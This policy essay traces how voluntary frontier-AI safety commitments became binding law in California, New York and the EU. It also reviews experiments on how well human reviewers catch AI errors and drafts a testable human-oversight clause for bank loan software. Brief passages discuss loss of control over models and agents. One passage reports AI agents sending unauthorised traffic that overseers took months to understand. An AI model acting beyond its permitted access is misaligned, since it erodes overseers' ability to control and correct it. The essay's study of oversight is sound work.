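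Anyone will be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, which is easier than checking whether its oversight is "adequate." The government can't punish a company under the accord for failing to hire one. But a company that announced an auditor and never hired one might be penalized under other laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

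On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. These plans will be a fair test of Floridi's claim that new declarations make binding rules less likely. If governments miss Guterres's deadline and issue another statement instead, they will repeat what happened between Seoul and Paris.

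### From the Seoul company promises to binding law

Seoul also produced the strongest evidence against the view that declarations only delay rules. On 21 May 2024, a day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu. The UK government said the commitments built on agreements from Bletchley, companies' earlier promises to the White House, and a G7 code of conduct.

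Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Anthropic had published its first such document in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google had followed before the Seoul meeting. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, published theirs in February 2025, within days of the deadline. The timing suggests that the promise had an effect. Some signatories, including Mistral AI, missed the deadline.

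Three governments then made similar documents a matter of law.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act with its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Promised | Code requires one, which goes to the European Commission | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
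| Maximum penalty | None | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforceable from | Never | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Independent experts drafted the European code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A company can follow the code to show that it meets these duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

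Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train models above a certain size and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must describe their thresholds and safeguards and publish a report with each new model, and they may not make false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

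New York legislators chose a definite duty over a vague one in the RAISE Act. The version they passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act, which resembles California's, drops that ban and requires companies to write and follow a framework. Colorado dropped its "reasonable care" requirement in much the same way a few months later.

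### How much came from Seoul

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed their promises in Seoul, so the promises can't have led to the duty in Article 55. They could have influenced how the experts who drafted the code spelled out that duty. The act does not mention a safety framework, but it required the drafters to take account of "international approaches".

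The connection is easier to document in California. In SB 53's findings, the legislature described publishing a safety framework as a practice that major developers had already established voluntarily, and added that not all of them reported consistently enough. Legislators thus traced a legal duty to a voluntary practice, but they credited that practice to the industry, not the Seoul summit. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had some connection to both the summit and the bill. As president of the Carnegie Endowment, he commented on the Seoul commitments in the British government's announcement, and a year later he and two others led the expert report that SB 53 drew on.

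The strongest commitment came at Seoul, where companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. California's legislators did not adopt this commitment, and their law does not set a threshold or forbid the release of any model. It requires a company to follow its own framework, which the company may rewrite if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that sets lenient thresholds can therefore comply more easily than one that sets strict ones.

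Even a fairly precise legal duty can depend on vague wording in a company's own documents, as an early dispute over California's SB 53 shows. The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this duty by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the relevant wording, which it had drafted itself, was ambiguous.

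Even so, this is a clear case of soft law that hardened, and the first enforceable duty came less than two years after Seoul. It contradicts Floridi's suggestion that AI declarations now mostly substitute for rules, but it is consistent with his indicators. The company commitments named the companies, set a deadline and required publication, so they met at least two of his four indicators and arguably three. He mentions them only as part of his score for the ministers' statement, which obscures the difference between the two documents.

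### Whether being specific was enough

The companies' promises may have become enforceable rules because they were specific. A journalist can quickly check whether a company kept a promise to "publish a safety framework by February 2025," and a legislator can turn that promise into a statute with little new drafting.

The ministers' statement came from the same summit as the company commitments, dealt with the same risks and had the same deadline. Shared thresholds would have been at least as specific as the company frameworks, but the ministers never produced them. Having a deadline and a definite product did not help, because 27 countries and the EU had to agree on how much danger was too much, whereas each company could write its framework alone.

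In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It was no less specific than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from the industry. SB 53 mainly required companies to write down and publish what many of them were already doing. British safety inspectors do something similar when they recognise an existing practice as the standard and then expect every employer to meet it.

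Being specific probably helped commitments become law, but the ones that did were also easy for the companies to meet, close to their existing practice, and taken up by lawmakers who could act alone. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributed. If existing practice matters as much as it seems to, the shutdown clause in the Paris Declaration has a better chance of becoming law than SB 1047 did, provided that the companies first build the mechanisms they promised.

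Few of the commitments that became enforceable concern human oversight. SB 53 uses the phrase only in its definition of a catastrophic risk. That definition includes a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and thereby killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess that risk, but the law doesn't require them to oversee anything in particular, and it doesn't define "meaningful". The European code comes closer to a definition by describing loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An evaluator can examine those three abilities, but the code doesn't set a standard for how reliable each has to be.

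## Whether human oversight can be given a test

The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September 2026 wanted AI under human "direction, oversight and control" but did not explain how the three differ. Anyone who wants to test for human oversight must first decide whether it means preventing a mistake or finding it later.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight mainly by timing and purpose. Control means operational measures, taken before or while a system acts, that prevent failures. Oversight mostly comes afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. A bank exercises control if a clerk has to approve each loan refusal before the letter goes out, and oversight if an auditor reads last month's refusals.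 Some oversight prevents harm, as when an alarm alerts a supervisor to odd behaviour, but only if the supervisor also has some means of control, such as an off switch.

Manheim and Homewood warn that laws on human oversight may lock in a confused meaning of the term, because writers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Suppose a company audits its software thoroughly every month but has no way to stop it while it is running. Regulators could disagree about whether this counts as human oversight, and a law that uses the phrase without defining it would not settle the question.

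Researchers don't agree on the meaning of control either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a town whose food deliveries collapse because of faulty software has lost control even if an engineer can switch the software off. Legislators can avoid this dispute by stating what people must be able to do. Chin and colleagues' account can help with that, because it divides control into noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Most experiments on overseers concern the first of these.

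### Whether overseers catch errors

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, and added material on some controversial American risk assessments, so the proportions may not hold for policies in general.

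Green concluded from existing research that people cannot reliably do what policies requiring human oversight expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. Green also thought the policies did harm, because they let agencies adopt flawed software and then blame the person supervising it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty match, the police chief and the technology companies all blamed the investigators. But Green cited one evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of their software's errors, and he thought it was still unclear to what extent better design could help.

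European Commission researchers have since tested oversight of the kind its AI Act requires. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each participant chose between two applicants for a loan or a job 12 times, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some received no AI advice, some received advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and some received advice from a program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of program it came from.

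The warning made no difference. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whether or not the program was biased. That is only slightly more often than someone choosing at random would have agreed with it, so they were not following it blindly, but their review did not stop the biased program from discriminating. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission's research service, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

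How many errors people catch depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with errors planted by the researchers. Participants caught 82 per cent of garbled numbers and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the task's rules to recognise. They spent about 55 seconds on each item. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no consistent effect, while people who distrusted AI did better than people who liked it. When participants had to supply the right figure themselves, they objected less often to both wrong and correct figures. A bank clerk might notice a mistyped salary but miss that the software had misapplied the bank's rule on self-employed income.

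Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5 per cent of the images correctly, down from 82.3 per cent. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

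Overseers are also poor judges of their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They were often highly confident even as they missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. An inspector would therefore learn little from asking reviewers how confident they are.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports better results. Twelve people with teaching experience checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and the researchers had falsified 26 of the ratings used in the analysis. Given one falsified rating and one sound one, the experts would have trusted the sound one more about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the experts had been told to verify the AI's ratings, and the researchers had discarded any planted error that could not be checked from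 the video.

A test of human oversight has to count false alarms as well as missed errors. A clerk who rejected every recommendation would catch all the mistakes but would also block the sound decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that AI recommendations change how much evidence people want before they object, and that this happens even to experts.

These experiments may not predict what happens in a real office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. A bank's software might be wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, and a reviewer who seldom sees a mistake may stop looking for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the tendency to over-rely on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the interface and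 who is accountable.

Still, a regulator can learn very little about how many errors a reviewer catches just from knowing that she is there. The same experiments show how to measure that number. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm.

### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the organisation. It proposes that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI should say publicly who inside the organisation can stop it, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation.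 An organisation that has done neither can meet the last requirement by saying so.

A bank that said only "Our lending software is subject to robust human oversight" would fail on all four counts. It could pass by saying, "Since 1 March, Anna Keller, our head of lending, has had the power to switch off the loan software. Last quarter, reviewers challenged 310 of 24,000 refusals and changed 95. An outside auditor watched her switch it off on 4 May."

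A journalist could check every part of that answer, but it doesn't show whether the oversight is any good. Changing 95 refusals would be an excellent result if the software had made 100 mistakes, but a poor one if it had made 2,000. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions changed after a challenge, but a bank also needs to estimate how many it should have changed.

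In support of their proposal they list fifty older mechanisms and label each with the question it illustrates.

| What the mechanism illustrates | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inside can say no | 14 | Any worker on a Toyota line can stop the factory |
| Someone outside checks | 13 | A jury tests the Royal Mint's coins |
| Checking keeps pace with action | 10 | Stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall |
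| All of these | 8 | The football referee |
| Why the answers must be public | 5 | Companies publish their accounts |

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that almost every mechanism on their list began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But the list doesn't record who started each mechanism or whether others had already joined, so readers can't use it to check the claim. Some entries fit the claim badly. The missile inspections of 1987 required a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and an international committee of bank supervisors agreed on the capital rules. Other entries are not mechanisms, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast.

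The coding is also hard to repeat. The paper describes no procedure for assigning the labels and no second coder, and its authors chose the examples to illustrate principles they already held. They call the examples "purely illustrative" and disclose that three of the authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. A better study would start from a list compiled by someone else, including mechanisms that failed or never spread, and have two people separately code the origin of each. The four requirements can stand without the fifty examples, because an answer with a name and a date is easier to check regardless of the referee's history.

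### Rewriting the sentence of September 2026

Companies write commitments much like the leaders'. Loring and Baptista (2026), in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, quote a common version, that AI outputs "shall be subject to human review", and point out that it does not specify who reviews them or what the reviewer sees.

No single clause could turn "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" into an enforceable duty for every system, because a person checking loans looks for different mistakes from a person checking X-rays. The version here covers only loan refusals. It starts with a duty-holder:

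> A bank that uses software to recommend refusing loans must keep those refusals under human direction, oversight and control.

A refused borrower now knows whom to complain about, but not what human review the bank must give her. American bills differ widely on this point. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* reports that it is often unclear whether a person must make the decision from the start or only hear appeals. It also reports that a more definite Washington State law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health care benefit.

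The next addition is a test, which replaces all three of the leaders' nouns:

> A trained reviewer must decide each case under the bank's written lending criteria before the bank informs the applicant. Each month the bank must mix in files where the software's recommendation breaks those criteria, and record how many the reviewers catch and how many sound recommendations they reverse. It must adopt any measure that would catch more errors, unless the measure costs more than three times the harm it would prevent. Once a year a named manager must switch the software off while an outside auditor watches.

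The criteria provide the direction, the reviewer and the switch provide control, and the monthly records provide oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense. The multiple of three is a disproportion factor like those in British safety law.

Somebody has to show whether a missing precaution would have cost too much. The bank has the figures, so the clause gives it the burden of proof:

> A bank that omits such a measure must prove that the cost would have exceeded this limit.

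As in British workplaces, recognised good practice can save small banks from having to study every possible measure:

> The regulator will publish practices that banks must follow unless they can show that another method catches at least as many errors.

The evidence for such a list is still thin, but two sources suggest what it might include. Green reports that people sometimes work better with an algorithm if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding the software doesn't hurt their careers when managers measure how many files they process.

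Finally, the clause needs an enforcer:

The regulator may inspect the records, plant its own files, order specific changes and fine the bank. A refused applicant may ask a court to order a fresh review.

The result is enforceable, but it is many times longer than the original and applies to one product in one industry.

### Whether the bank needs a second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer handles 400 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds each. The software is wrong in 8 of them, and the planted files show that she catches 30 per cent of errors, or 2.4 a day on average. A second reviewer would cost €300 a day. If they split the files equally, each would have 144 seconds per file, and together they would catch 60 per cent of errors, or 4.8 a day.

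The second reviewer therefore catches 2.4 extra errors a day, at a cost of

€300 ÷ 2.4 = €125 for each extra error

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the bank to hire him only if a wrongful refusal did more than €125 of harm. A disproportion factor of 3 would lower that threshold to €125 ÷ 3, or about €42, and a factor of 10 would lower it to €12.50.

The answer also depends on the other figures, as the table shows.

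| Assumption | Extra errors caught per day | Cost per extra error | Required if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.4 | €125 | €42 |
| Two reviewers catch only 40 per cent | 0.8 | €375 | €125 |
| The software makes only 2 errors a day | 0.6 | €500 | €167 |
| The second reviewer also approves one bad loan a day, which loses €200 | 2.4 | €208 | €69 |

If a wrongly refused applicant borrows €10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate two percentage points higher, she pays about €200 more in the first year. On that estimate, the bank has to hire the second reviewer in all four cases unless it finds a cheaper measure that works as well, perhaps hiding the software's recommendation until the first reviewer has formed her own view.

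The 60 per cent figure is the weakest. Beck and colleagues' participants spent as long on the items they got wrong as on those they got right, and the evidence on whether slower participants did better overall was mixed. Doubling the time per file may not double the errors caught, so the bank would have to test the arrangement with planted files before relying on it.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a similar calculation for an AI model that checks another AI's financial summaries. Looking up every line takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours, so a full check saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5 per cent. The AI reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but did not follow the calculation exactly.

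### When AI works faster than people can check

Critics can object that a test built around a reviewer is useless for systems that act in milliseconds. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* recounts how a self-driving car in 2018 alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before it killed a pedestrian. No amount of training would have let the driver take over in time. Review is also difficult for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the output, and that some errors are irreversible, so somebody has to supervise the agent while it works.

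One reply is to have people make the decisions before the system runs. Engineers set the limits of a car's fuel injection in advance, so nobody supervises it as it runs. A regulator could test such limits by trying to make the system exceed them. But Manheim and Homewood point out that setting limits in advance requires engineers to specify the system and the situations it will encounter, which they often cannot do for general-purpose AI.

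Checking a random sample of decisions can help where they are reversible. Suppose an insurer's software decides 4 million small claims a day. Checking them all would take 10,000 reviewers at 400 claims each, but one reviewer could check a random 400. If she finds an average of 2.4 errors a day, and tests with planted errors show that she catches 30 per cent, then about 8 in 400 decisions are wrong, or 80,000 a day. The insurer can then stop the software and reopen the claims. Sampling offers much less protection against an agent that deletes a hospital's records.

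People can also concentrate on reviewing the cases most likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference in how much human review they needed.

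Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies building AI publish two times for each new generation: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team needed to complete a predefined review. They don't claim that any ratio between the two is safe. Companies would also have to state in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step. As an example of the delay they want to measure, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite OpenAI, whose engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

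None of these methods works for every system. Manheim and Homewood accept that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and want developers to make a case that their methods are sufficient for the risk. If a developer can't do so for a dangerous use, the system fails the test, which is a reason not to use it there. Fast systems often fail this test, which is inconvenient for their makers but doesn't make the test unworkable.

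### Paperwork and easy tests

The objection about paperwork is harder to answer, because a bank controls much of the evidence. Its reviewers might catch 82 per cent of planted files with garbled numbers but only 31 per cent of those with misapplied rules, so the regulator would have to choose the files itself, or at least audit the bank's choice. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted files, and rewarding them for overriding the software would produce more overrides, including wrong ones.

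Manheim and Homewood propose a standard form on which developers record the risks each method of supervision addresses, the conditions it needs, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. They want outsiders to examine these claims, since otherwise nobody could tell them from "safety-washing". The form can reveal that a company never considered how its reviewers might fail, but a company that fills it in well may still supervise badly.

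Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the figures as soon as they matter, so they want an independent supervisor to keep the raw logs. They also recognise a danger in naming people, because someone who fears personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. For a loan clerk, that will often mean agreeing with the software.

More fundamentally, planted errors work only where people agree on what counts as an error. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of the 34 ratings they had falsified. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can plant a misread payslip or a misapplied criterion in a file, but not a mistaken prediction. To test for discrimination, a regulator could submit pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's nationality and compare the outcomes, without knowing which outcome was right. It would be much harder to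 plant errors in judgments such as whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth.

A regulator could check the scores against later results, such as the share of borrowers' complaints that an ombudsman upholds against each bank. If banks with high scores did no better than banks with low scores, the regulator would have to change the test.
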